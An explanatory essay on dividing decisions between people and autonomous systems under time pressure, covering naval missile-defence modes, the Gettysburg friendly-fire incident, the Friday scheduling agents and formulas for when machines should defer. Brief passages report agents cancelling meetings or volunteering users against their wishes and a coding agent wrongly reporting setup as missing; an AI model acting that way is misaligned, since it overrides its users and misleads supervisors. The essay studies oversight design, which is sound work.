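# How people and autonomous machines share command under time pressure and risk

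## What does it mean to share command with a machine?

Command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment that an organisation uses to decide what its forces or facilities do and to make sure they do it. The term is military, but airline crews and nuclear reactor operators do the same kind of work. Machines now make some of the decisions in all these settings, often because they react faster than a person can check them. Research on how to divide decisions between people and machines comes from engineering psychology, military doctrine, safety engineering and, more recently, work on AI agents.

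How people and machines divide command is easiest to see when time is shortest. From October 2023, the American destroyer USS Carney spent months in the Red Sea shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen. When an anti-ship ballistic missile was on its way, the crew had to settle whether it was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether anyone was out on deck, where a launch might injure them. The ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, later told reporters that this took nine to 20 seconds (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The ship fought 51 engagements in six months, according to Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024). Hlad (2026), in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, reports that USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. later warded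 off scores of Iranian missiles and drones on a ten-month deployment.

The crew and its equipment must make at least five decisions in those few seconds. They must detect an object, identify it as a missile and not a friendly aircraft, choose a response, carry it out, and stop if the identification turns out to be wrong. Crews do much of the choosing in advance, by working out and rehearsing what Robertson called "pre-planned responses".

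That split between earlier and later matches an old distinction between command and control. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as adjusting those conditions as events unfold. On the Carney, much of the command was finished before the missile left the ground.

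### In, on and out of the loop

An autonomous agent, in the broad sense, is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if they must approve each action, "on the loop" if they can watch the agent and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they cannot intervene in time.

These labels are of little use for a whole ship, because the crew's role differs from task to task. The crew is out of the loop for detection, since nobody approves each radar return. An officer who must order a missile launch is in the loop for that launch. If the ship also has a gun that fires automatically at whatever gets through, the same officer may be on the loop for the gun, perhaps for only part of the engagement. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes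 an arrangement of this kind for an incoming missile. The operator can override the machine until a critical time limit, after which the defences fire automatically. The operator therefore goes from on the loop to out of it in a few seconds, without anyone switching modes.

The key factor in each case is the intervention window, the time from when a person can first notice a wrong action to the last moment anyone can stop it. Suppose an engagement lasts fifteen seconds. A wrong identification appears on the officer's screen at second five, and the interceptor leaves its launcher at second twelve. The window is seven seconds, which must be enough time to read the screen, doubt it and give a counter-order. Now suppose that a week earlier the captain gave the gun an advance authorisation, a human decision that a machine may act alone if stated conditions hold. The gun could then fire at anything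 that met certain conditions of speed and heading. If the captain set those conditions badly, the officers had a week to find the mistake.

In the most extreme cases, people have almost no time to make a decision. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun, which can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). An object moving at the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about five and a half seconds.

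Writers also use the labels differently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person on the loop control "only over autonomy planning", which is much less than the power to stop an action under way. The United States sorts its weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, but no definition of a lethal autonomous weapon has international agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" systems, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that.

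### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had wanted something finer than three labels long before this. The best-known attempt comes from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, machines with cameras and mechanical arms that a person steers from the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten steps from a person doing nearly everything to a computer doing everything. In paraphrase, with the loop labels added:

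| Level | What the computer does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision that the person has fully worked out | In the loop |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the person need not follow | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
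| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always tells the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if it judges that they should know | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | Out of the loop |

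Level 6 assumes that the person has "plenty of time", which an undersea operator might have but a destroyer's crew does not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated level 6 as allowing the person a restricted time to veto. The two wordings describe the same machine with different amounts of time to intervene. If that time is short enough, a system built for level 6 works like one at level 7.

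The larger change in 2000 was that Parasuraman and colleagues replaced a system's single number with a separate level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each level can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A ship can therefore have a highly automatic radar and a wholly manual trigger, and designers can change one without changing the other.

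Here is one plausible way to place the ship's decisions on that grid. The levels are only illustrative, because real crews change modes with the threat and Robertson gave no details of his weapons. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for choices of action, so it fits sensing only loosely.

| Decision | Function | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the missile | Gathering information | 7 or higher: the radar searches and reports without asking |
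| Identify it | Analysing information | 3 or 4: the system proposes an identity and an officer accepts or corrects it |
| Choose a response | Choosing | 3 or 4: the system proposes a weapon and an officer decides |
| Fire | Acting | 5 for a launch on an officer's order, 6 or 7 for a gun in automatic mode |
| Stop | All four again | Often 1: a person must see the error, understand it, decide and give the order |

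The last row, stopping, does not fit the scheme well because it requires a second pass through all four functions. People have to make that pass in whatever time the first one has left, often with little help. A design can rate as cautious on every other row and still leave the crew with no workable way to call off a mistake.

The main objection to levels of any kind is that they leave out how the person and the machine depend on each other. They describe only how much of the work the machine does, as if work were a fixed quantity and anything given to the machine reduced the person's share by the same amount. Imagine two ships at level 5 for firing. On one, the screen shows the word "hostile" and a button. On the other, it also shows which sensors support that judgement, how old their data are and whether any of them has failed. Both ships are at the same level, but only the officer on the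 second can check the machine's judgement. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised part of this problem, writing that automation changes human activity and can place new demands for coordination on the operator. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously readers had taken the list.

The objection is right about what the levels omit, but they are still useful for showing what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 the ship holds its fire, and at level 6 it shoots. Cowen and Williams call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. They prefer consent, except when almost no time is available, because it keeps operators engaged and so less prone to automation bias (following a machine's output, or its silence, against other evidence).

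### Authority, intervention and responsibility

"Who is in control?" can mean three things: who has authority, which is the right to decide; who is able to intervene in time to change the outcome; and who has responsibility, which is having to answer for the result. In slow work the same person usually has all three, so it is easy to assume that they always go together.

On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had misidentified them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the interceptor hit. The crew of the second jet watched another interceptor turn toward them and pass one or two plane lengths behind, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

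The captain had the authority to shoot and used it, so by the usual labels this was a decision with a human in the loop. But the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been failing on and off during the cruise, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship had also cut back its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The War Zone reports that the Navy's investigators still judged the decision to shoot wrong, given all the information available to the captain. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain it, so he gave his approval without catching the false identification.

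People in several places had reason to stop the firing, but none of them managed to in time. The aviators knew the target was friendly and could only eject or accelerate. On the cruiser, calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the investigation, recounts that people on the carrier heard a voice on the radio circuit say "Stop shooting at us", and that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes while no orders came. Some of those who heard the call were on the staff of the whole strike group, but their rank did not help them intervene sooner.

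Responsibility fell mostly on the captain. Investigators called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists other causes they found: too little joint training with the strike group, a lack of cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in the identification system affected other ships besides the Gettysburg, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting its combat software.

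According to The War Zone, the investigators held that the captain had been able to understand and mitigate both the faulty equipment and his crew's weak proficiency. He could have done so in the days and weeks before the attack, when he still had time to deal with a known fault. This partly answers the objection that it is unfair to blame a captain for trusting equipment he had no time to check. The argument is weaker for anything he could not have learned in advance, and the investigators conceded that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control.

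Official texts tend to keep responsibility with people however the work is divided. A bill that a US Senate committee endorsed in June 2026 would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Barnes and colleagues also leave authority with the operator, though they say circumstances may require the machine to take the initiative. They admit that this looks like a contradiction, and that a person may have no practical chance to agree to each step when conditions change fast. A rule can assign authority and responsibility, but a person's ability to intervene depends on the time available, the displays and the training.

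### Fixed rules and AI agents

The machine discussed so far follows rules. The simplest automatic gun compares an object's speed, heading and range with set values and fires if they match. Its designers can write the rule down, and a captain who authorises it in advance knows, at least in outline, what he is authorising. The gun counts as an autonomous agent in the broad sense, but a very limited one.

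An AI agent consists of a general-purpose model, usually a language model, and software that gives it memory, tools, and a loop in which the result of one step feeds the next. A person gives it an objective and leaves the method open. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list seven properties that set these systems apart. Such a system keeps information from one session to the next, adjusts its priorities as circumstances change, and connects to a growing set of tools and databases. It works out new actions that its designers did not list, and it chooses which sources to consult. Small variations build up from step to step, so identical starting points can lead to different results. It also hands parts of a job to other agents, often in ordinary language.

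Armed forces are already buying such systems for command work. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. This looks like a low level on the 1978 scale, a 2 or a 3, where a person still makes the decisions.

Looking at the four functions separately is less reassuring. In one scenario, Richard and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the shared picture of the sea and sky for a group of warships. It judges where the picture has gaps, picks which radar, aircraft or allied report to query, and keeps its memory across changes of watch, so each new officer inherits a picture built by other people and the agent. Its level is low for choosing and acting but close to the top for gathering information, and what it gathers determines what the commander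 can decide about. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent acquires decision rights in this way, often without the organisation having decided to grant them.

When agents delegate to other agents, activity also speeds up, which leaves less time between a failure and its effects on the commander's picture. But an agent's mistake can escape supervision even without time pressure, because a person can intervene only if they can notice that something is wrong. If the agent never queried the one sensor that would have contradicted its picture, and the screen doesn't show the omission, the officer may see no reason to intervene even with hours to stop the mistake.

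## When should a machine act without waiting for a person?

A machine that asks a person for a decision may not get an answer in time. The person may be busy, or may never have seen the question. Someone has to decide beforehand how long the machine waits and what it does after that. In principle, it should stop waiting once the harm from a little more delay would outweigh the likely benefit of the person's better judgement. This rule is hard to apply because designers often have to guess how fast people will answer, how good their answers will be and how good the machine's own decision would be.

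Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem in a low-stakes setting. They built software assistants, each called Friday, for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Its most frequent and hardest decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge of this but was often away from their desk, and colleagues might be left sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

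### Why a fixed time limit failed

The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues turned up for meetings, heard nothing and wasted their time. The researchers then made Friday decide alone if the user had not replied within five minutes.

This helped, but running the system around the clock exposed some serious mistakes. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something. Tambe's cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. Another time, it volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another user's Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied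 its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover with a fixed time limit was too rigid. They replaced it with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that either transfer control or delay the deadline. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the deadline. The five-minute rule is H(5)A. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, asks again, and decides alone if there is still no reply. Because the software plans the whole sequence at the start, it can compare one long postponement with several short ones.

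### How long to wait

To choose between strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, which is the value of every possible outcome weighted by its probability. The calculation needs the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of an answer at each moment, the cost of delay, and the price and effect of buying time. For the strategy "ask the person, then act alone after T seconds", a simplified version of their formula is:

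EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t)[qH − w(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)][qM − w(T)]

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers before the limit. f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, qH is the value of the person's decision, and w(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which no answer comes by then. F(T) is the probability that the person has answered by time T, and qM is the value of the machine's decision.

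Suppose that answers arrive at a constant rate λ, so that someone who has not yet replied is as likely to do so in the next second as they were at the start. Waiting slightly longer then gains λ(qH − qM), the chance of an answer times the improvement it would bring. It costs w′(T), the rate at which the cost of waiting is rising at that moment. If the cost rises ever faster, the best limit is the point where the two are equal:

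w′(T) = λ(qH − qM)

In an example with invented numbers, the person takes 20 seconds to answer on average, so λ is 0.05 per second. Their decision is worth 0.95 and the machine's 0.80, on a scale where a perfect decision is worth 1. Waiting t seconds reduces the value of either decision by 0.0005t², which is 0.05 after ten seconds and 0.2 after twenty. If the machine has already waited T seconds, waiting one more gains 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 and loses 0.001T. These are equal when T is 7.5, so the best limit is 7.5 seconds.

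| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The machine acts at once | 0.80 |
| It asks, then acts alone after 7.5 seconds | about 0.825 |
| It asks, then acts alone after 20 seconds | about 0.79 |
| It asks and waits without limit | 0.55 |

Even under the best rule, which is to wait up to 7.5 seconds, the machine usually decides alone because the person answers in time in only about 31% of cases. Asking brings a small gain, but a poorly chosen time limit can easily erase it. A 20-second limit, which matches the person's average response time, does worse than never asking.

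The result depends on the harm from delay growing at an increasing rate. If every second of delay does the same harm, a time limit on waiting doesn't help. The machine should leave the decision with the person for as long as it takes if each second of waiting is worth that harm, and act at once if it isn't. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Taking a decision back makes sense when each further second of delay does more harm than the last, as when people are gathering in a meeting room or a missile is approaching.

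A machine's own doubt is a poor signal for when to ask a person, because the formula depends on the gap between qH and qM. If a faint radar track would confuse the officer as much as the machine, asking about it only uses up time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the equivalent rule from research on "learning to defer", in which a model hands a case over when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

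### How the strategies worked in practice

The rebuilt Friday served about ten people from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as handing over a decision a few minutes earlier than necessary. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually ordered at least half of those delays on its own.

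No single strategy suited every meeting. The researchers calculated that for a small meeting with the user at their desk, acting at once scored 14.8, asking first and then acting scored 41.9, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no higher than acting at once. They simulated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. For choosing speakers, however, conditions changed little from week to week, and the researchers got nearly the same timing after replacing the whole planner with three lines of code for "ask, then act alone."

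This evidence is encouraging but limited. The users included the researchers themselves, the comparison was only before and after, and the worst possible outcome was a badly handled meeting. One finding is also less reassuring for command and control, because it shows that high stakes do not by themselves lead this kind of model to consult a person. As the harm from keeping colleagues waiting increased, Friday at first asked its user more often, then less. When waiting was very harmful, it acted alone even though its own decisions were poor, because a slow reply would have done too much harm.

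### Consent and veto

Many systems use a simpler arrangement than a planned strategy, either management by consent or management by exception (consent and veto for short). If the person always answers correctly and in time, the two give the same result. They differ when the person is silent:

| Arrangement | The proposed action was right | The proposed action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, no answer | The machine fails to do something it should have done (an error of omission) | Nothing happens, which is correct |
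| Veto, no answer | The machine acts, which is correct | The machine does something it should not have done (an error of commission) |

Whether a machine should act when no person responds depends on which error is worse and how often the machine is right. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, C the harm from acting wrongly and O the harm from wrongly holding back. Acting without a response is better on average if p is greater than C/(C + O). If a commander counts shooting down a friendly aircraft as nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the machine should fire without a response only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A commander with hundreds of people aboard might reverse those weights. The threshold would then fall to 10%, and the ship would fire even at objects that are probably friendly.

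The machine also cannot tell why an officer is silent. Under veto, it treats silence as permission whether the officer has checked the target and agrees, is looking at another screen, or has been cut off by a broken data link.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In the veto version, the drones armed and fired by themselves when the rules of engagement allowed it, after a countdown of up to 30 seconds in which the operator could stop them. In the others, the operator had to give the commands. Drones in the veto version spent the least time waiting for the operator. According to the study's summary, they also wrongly destroyed more friendly targets, but the evidence for this is weak. There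 were only eight such errors across all versions, the difference between versions was not statistically significant, and fully manual control also seemed to produce more of them than the two versions with intermediate automation. The experiment supports the claim that a veto system is faster, but it is too small to show how much the added speed reduces safety.

Consent also fails when people say yes without looking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which suggests that many do so by reflex. Considered approval can be wrong too, as it was on the Gettysburg.

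Some people move from consent to veto on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks odd. They then have to judge when something is odd enough to interrupt. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it, and later wrongly reported that part of the setup was missing. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it carry on. A supervisor who takes over must also decide when to hand control back.

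A transfer-of-control strategy can also return control to the person automatically after signs of trouble, instead of after a set time. By default, Claude Code now sends each action through an automated check instead of asking the user. Anthropic says the tool goes back to asking for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

### How far to trust the numbers

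In the illustration above, the person's decision is worth 0.95 however little time they have. People who must answer in seven seconds may do worse. If haste reduces qH to 0.85, the best limit falls to 2.5 seconds and asking adds only about 0.003 to the expected value. A shorter limit may rush people even more, which seems to justify an even shorter one. A designer who keeps shortening the limit for this reason can end up removing the person altogether, when asking earlier might have been better.

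The value of the machine's decision, qM, is often the least certain number. Suppose the designer believes qM is 0.80 when it is really 0.60. With the 7.5-second limit, the system's expected value is about 0.69 instead of 0.825. Correcting the limit to 17.5 seconds raises it only to about 0.72, because most of the loss comes from relying on a machine that is worse than the designer believed. The estimate of qM is also likely to be furthest off in situations the designers did not foresee, where a person's judgement would be most useful.

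Answers also do not arrive at a constant rate in practice. Friday's users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. A long silence can be a sign that the person is away. Scerri and colleagues point out that someone who receives many requests at once will answer each more slowly. In the illustration, doubling the average answer time to 40 seconds halves the best limit.

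In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents competing for the attention of one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. They prove that scoring each task separately cannot give the best order for answering, because every question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations, it cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. However, the model assumes that every answer is correct, so it does not cover a tired supervisor who starts making mistakes.

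### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

An average can hide a rare disaster. Two machines can both make decisions worth 0.80 on average, even if one scores 0.80 every time and the other scores 0.90 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −99.1 in the remaining one. The formula gives both machines the same 7.5-second limit, though few people would want to leave the second one unattended.

One alternative is to average only the worst cases, a measure that financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. Over the worst 1% of cases, the steady machine still scores 0.80 and the other scores −9.1. This separates the two machines clearly, but only if someone knows how often the disaster happens, which is hard to estimate because rare events leave few records.

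A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. It works well when one option is harmless, such as not sending a payment today. It is much less useful to a ship's captain who may kill friendly aviators by firing or lose the crew by holding fire.

Scerri and colleagues let users forbid their software, Friday, to take certain actions or enter certain situations. One rule forbade it to decide alone five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already heard whether the user was coming. Friday put avoiding a forbidden outcome ahead of any gain in expected utility, and it ruled out any earlier action that had some chance of leading to one. Ten such rules from different users together eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the model.

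They also prove that an agent planning this way will never break a prohibition if it can avoid doing so. The proof holds only if the model of the world is right and someone has listed the bad outcome as prohibited. Demanding zero risk is also a problem because, in a realistic model, almost any action has some tiny chance of ending badly. The designers must either forbid nearly everything or treat small probabilities as zero.

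Guidance for AI agents often uses a cruder form of prohibition. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person before acting if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over a limit. Even an agent that is 99.9% confident must therefore ask before it permanently deletes files. This protects against rare disasters without requiring an estimate of their probability. But the rule sets no time limit, so it amounts to consent, and the agent may do nothing when it urgently needs to act.

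*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead calculates what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. If that share is a, reviewing an action costs c and an unreviewed action causes expected harm h, the average cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where β represents the spread of errors when later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. In the book's illustration, the best share is 78% when the harm is about a third of the cost of review, 8% when it is four-fifths, and zero when the harm exceeds the cost of review. The formula makes review depend on the stakes, but h is again an average, and the model assumes that a reviewer is always available.

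### Buying time

When a machine must either act now or keep waiting for a person, the best option is often to do something harmless that postpones the choice. A bank can hold a payment, and a coding agent can edit a copy of the files. Some machines can enter a safe state, such as stopped or landed, but a ship under missile attack has no equivalent. For actions that can be undone, Scerri and colleagues suggest letting the agent decide and allowing the person to reverse the decision afterwards. This gives the person more time to intervene without making anyone wait.

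Suppose that in the earlier illustration the machine can take a step that prevents any loss from waiting during the first 20 seconds. The person will answer within that time in about 63% of cases, and the expected value rises from 0.825 to about 0.90. The step is worth taking if it loses less than about 0.08 in value itself. If the person needed 200 seconds on average, the same pause would be worth only about 0.014, because an answer would still be unlikely. If they needed two seconds, it would be worth about 0.004, because the answer would have come anyway. Scerri and colleagues also found in their model that extra time is worth most when a reply is neither very unlikely nor about to arrive.

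When an agent works through a long chain of steps, it matters when it pauses to ask a person for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a person can correct the most before the agent commits to an action, and less as side effects accumulate. Asking later may show whether help is needed, but the agent could take an irreversible step in the meantime. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent waiting for a reply continues with the parts of its task that do not depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of such work can therefore gain by asking sooner, since the person may reply before that work runs out.

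Machines and people can also delay too often. After the meeting that moved almost 50 times, the researchers made it effectively impossible to postpone any meeting a fourth time. Mitchell and colleagues let their drone operators request later deadlines for targets. The operators whose software recommended these delays requested the most and scored worst in the busy sessions. They often kept asking until the last moment while other drones needed attention, and the delays they got tended to cause problems later in the schedule.

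## How do armed forces divide decisions when they have seconds or minutes?

The captain and crew of a ship under missile attack cannot safely delay their response, so they must decide beforehand what the ship's automated defenses may do alone, mainly by choosing an operating mode. Planners picking targets for an air campaign have hours or days, and leaders warned of a nuclear attack have minutes, so they divide the work differently.

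### The modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system aboard American cruisers and destroyers, including the Carney and the Gettysburg. Patriot is the US Army's land-based counterpart. Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, is a simpler system that combines a radar and a rotary cannon on one mounting to shoot at whatever gets past the ship's missiles. All three can fire without a human order if the crew selects that mode.

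| Mode | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis and Patriot, manual identification | Shows each radar track and the data on it | Label the track friend, unknown or hostile |
| Aegis and Patriot, automatic identification | Labels the track from its position, speed and reply to a friend-or-foe signal | Can check the label |
| Aegis "Auto SM", Patriot semi-automatic | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Must order the launch |
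| Aegis "Auto-Special", Patriot automatic | Fires at anything that meets set conditions | Can halt the engagement |
| Phalanx, manual | Searches, tracks and recommends firing | Must order the gun to fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Searches, tracks and fires | Can order it to hold fire |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Aegis and Patriot modes and finds that the two systems work very similarly. In both, identification and firing are separate settings, so a crew can let the machine label the tracks but keep the launch decision. This is less cautious than it looks, because the officer is then deciding whether to shoot at something already labelled hostile on the screen. In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, an operator confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had wrongly labelled hostile.

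Navy crews control the automatic functions of Aegis by entering if-then rules called "doctrine" statements. Under these rules, the system can label tracks, clear false ones such as weather from the display, or, with a type of rule called Auto-Special, fire. The crew can activate the rules one at a time or together. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) also describes a firing inhibit switch, which blocks launches even when an Auto-Special rule is active.

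Patriot's automatic mode gives its crew fewer choices. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. After one approval, Safeguard ran the battle largely automatically. That made sense because almost nothing friendly would be in the way at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets, yet its automatic mode is still mostly all or nothing, and operators have few points at which they can influence what it does short of stopping it.

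The Army at first instructed Patriot units not to use automatic mode. That changed once Patriot began to shoot at ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because those engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to approve each step. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. The Navy continued to prefer human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several sailors usually help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Under this approach, the cruiser USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. How much judgement people exercise therefore depends at least as much on staffing, training and habit as on the system's mode.

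### What the crew can still stop

A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but a Phalanx operator has almost no time to intervene once the gun starts firing. It fires 150 rounds in the two seconds an operator might take to see a mistake and order it to hold fire. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked onto a cloud of metal strips that the nearby battleship Missouri had released to decoy an Iraqi missile, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

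A person with the power to stop a weapon may still misunderstand which order will let it fire. After Patriot's first friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, commanders wanted a further check before each launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could choose a target but not fire. This added a human approval step without changing the software. However, an order to bring the launchers to ready now gave the system permission to fire, even though it sounded like preparation. Hawley reports that in the second shootdown, a director gave that order without intending to shoot.

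The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A more senior officer with a wider view of the airspace now had to approve every launch. This reduces the risk to friendly aircraft, but approval takes time, and a ballistic missile may land before it comes. Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to approve launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

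### Setting the conditions beforehand

With an Auto-Special rule, a captain authorises fire in advance against a whole class of objects. Suppose the rule allows the ship to fire at anything that is within 20 nautical miles, flying below 1,000 feet, closing faster than 500 knots and giving no friendly transponder reply. A sea-skimming missile would match, but so would a friendly jet flying low and fast with a broken transponder. Raising the speed to 600 knots would spare the jet but let many cruise missiles through. The captain has to choose between these errors before any real target appears.

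The authorisation also needs limits on where and when it applies, and someone must have the power to cancel it. A rule that is sensible in a narrow strait for four hours may be dangerous once the ship's own aircraft start returning. If the captain can cancel the rule only by sending a message that the machine may not receive, the rule should expire at a set time.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes turning such authorisations into a formal document, an "advance control directive". It is meant for periods when people can't usefully intervene, either because events move too fast or because they move so slowly that nobody stays attentive, as when a drone submarine takes weeks to cross an ocean. It is also meant for swarms, in which too many machines act at once for one person to follow.

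Commanders would prepare the directive in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and people who have operated the equipment. They would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow missions until they could follow each decision. The directive would set out the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the machine to keep records for later review. Devitt wants the directive to cover failures to act too. If an unmanned vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat, the commander should already have decided whether the vessel will reveal its position to help.

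Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves. It shows that a decision made in advance can carry moral and legal weight later, even when someone may die as a result. Courts and doctors give more weight to a directive when the patient has had several informed conversations than when the patient only ticked a box. By the same reasoning, a commander who signs after an incomplete or slanted briefing has not properly authorised anything.

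Evidence from medicine also gives the best reason for doubt. Devitt cites a 2020 review of advance care planning that found little connection between the directives and the outcomes that matter to patients. Illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed, and patients may want something different from what they wrote down. War is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy has good reason to make it so.

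Devitt answers that machines can be limited to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that they will not depart from what the commander authorised. This is persuasive for robots that search a collapsed mine, one of her own examples. For weapons, that consistency is also a risk, because a machine that follows its instructions faithfully will keep following them after the reason for them has gone, whereas a doctor can see that a patient's old instruction no longer fits and ask the family.

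Her scheme includes a partial remedy. The machine is supposed to compare what it senses with the conditions described in the directive, and could hold fire or return home if they differ. But this catches only differences the machine can sense. In one of Devitt's examples, a truck-recognition program may be 95% confident that a cardboard decoy is a truck, because the decoy looks like what it learned to recognise. A captain's rule about speed and altitude would likewise miss a change in who is flying the aircraft.

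Devitt argues that if a state thinks a weapon is justified, the directive should contain the justification and name the people responsible. She does not argue that any specific weapon is. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further, asking for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A directive written for a period without communication can't meet that demand during that period, however carefully the commander prepared it.

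### AI-supported targeting

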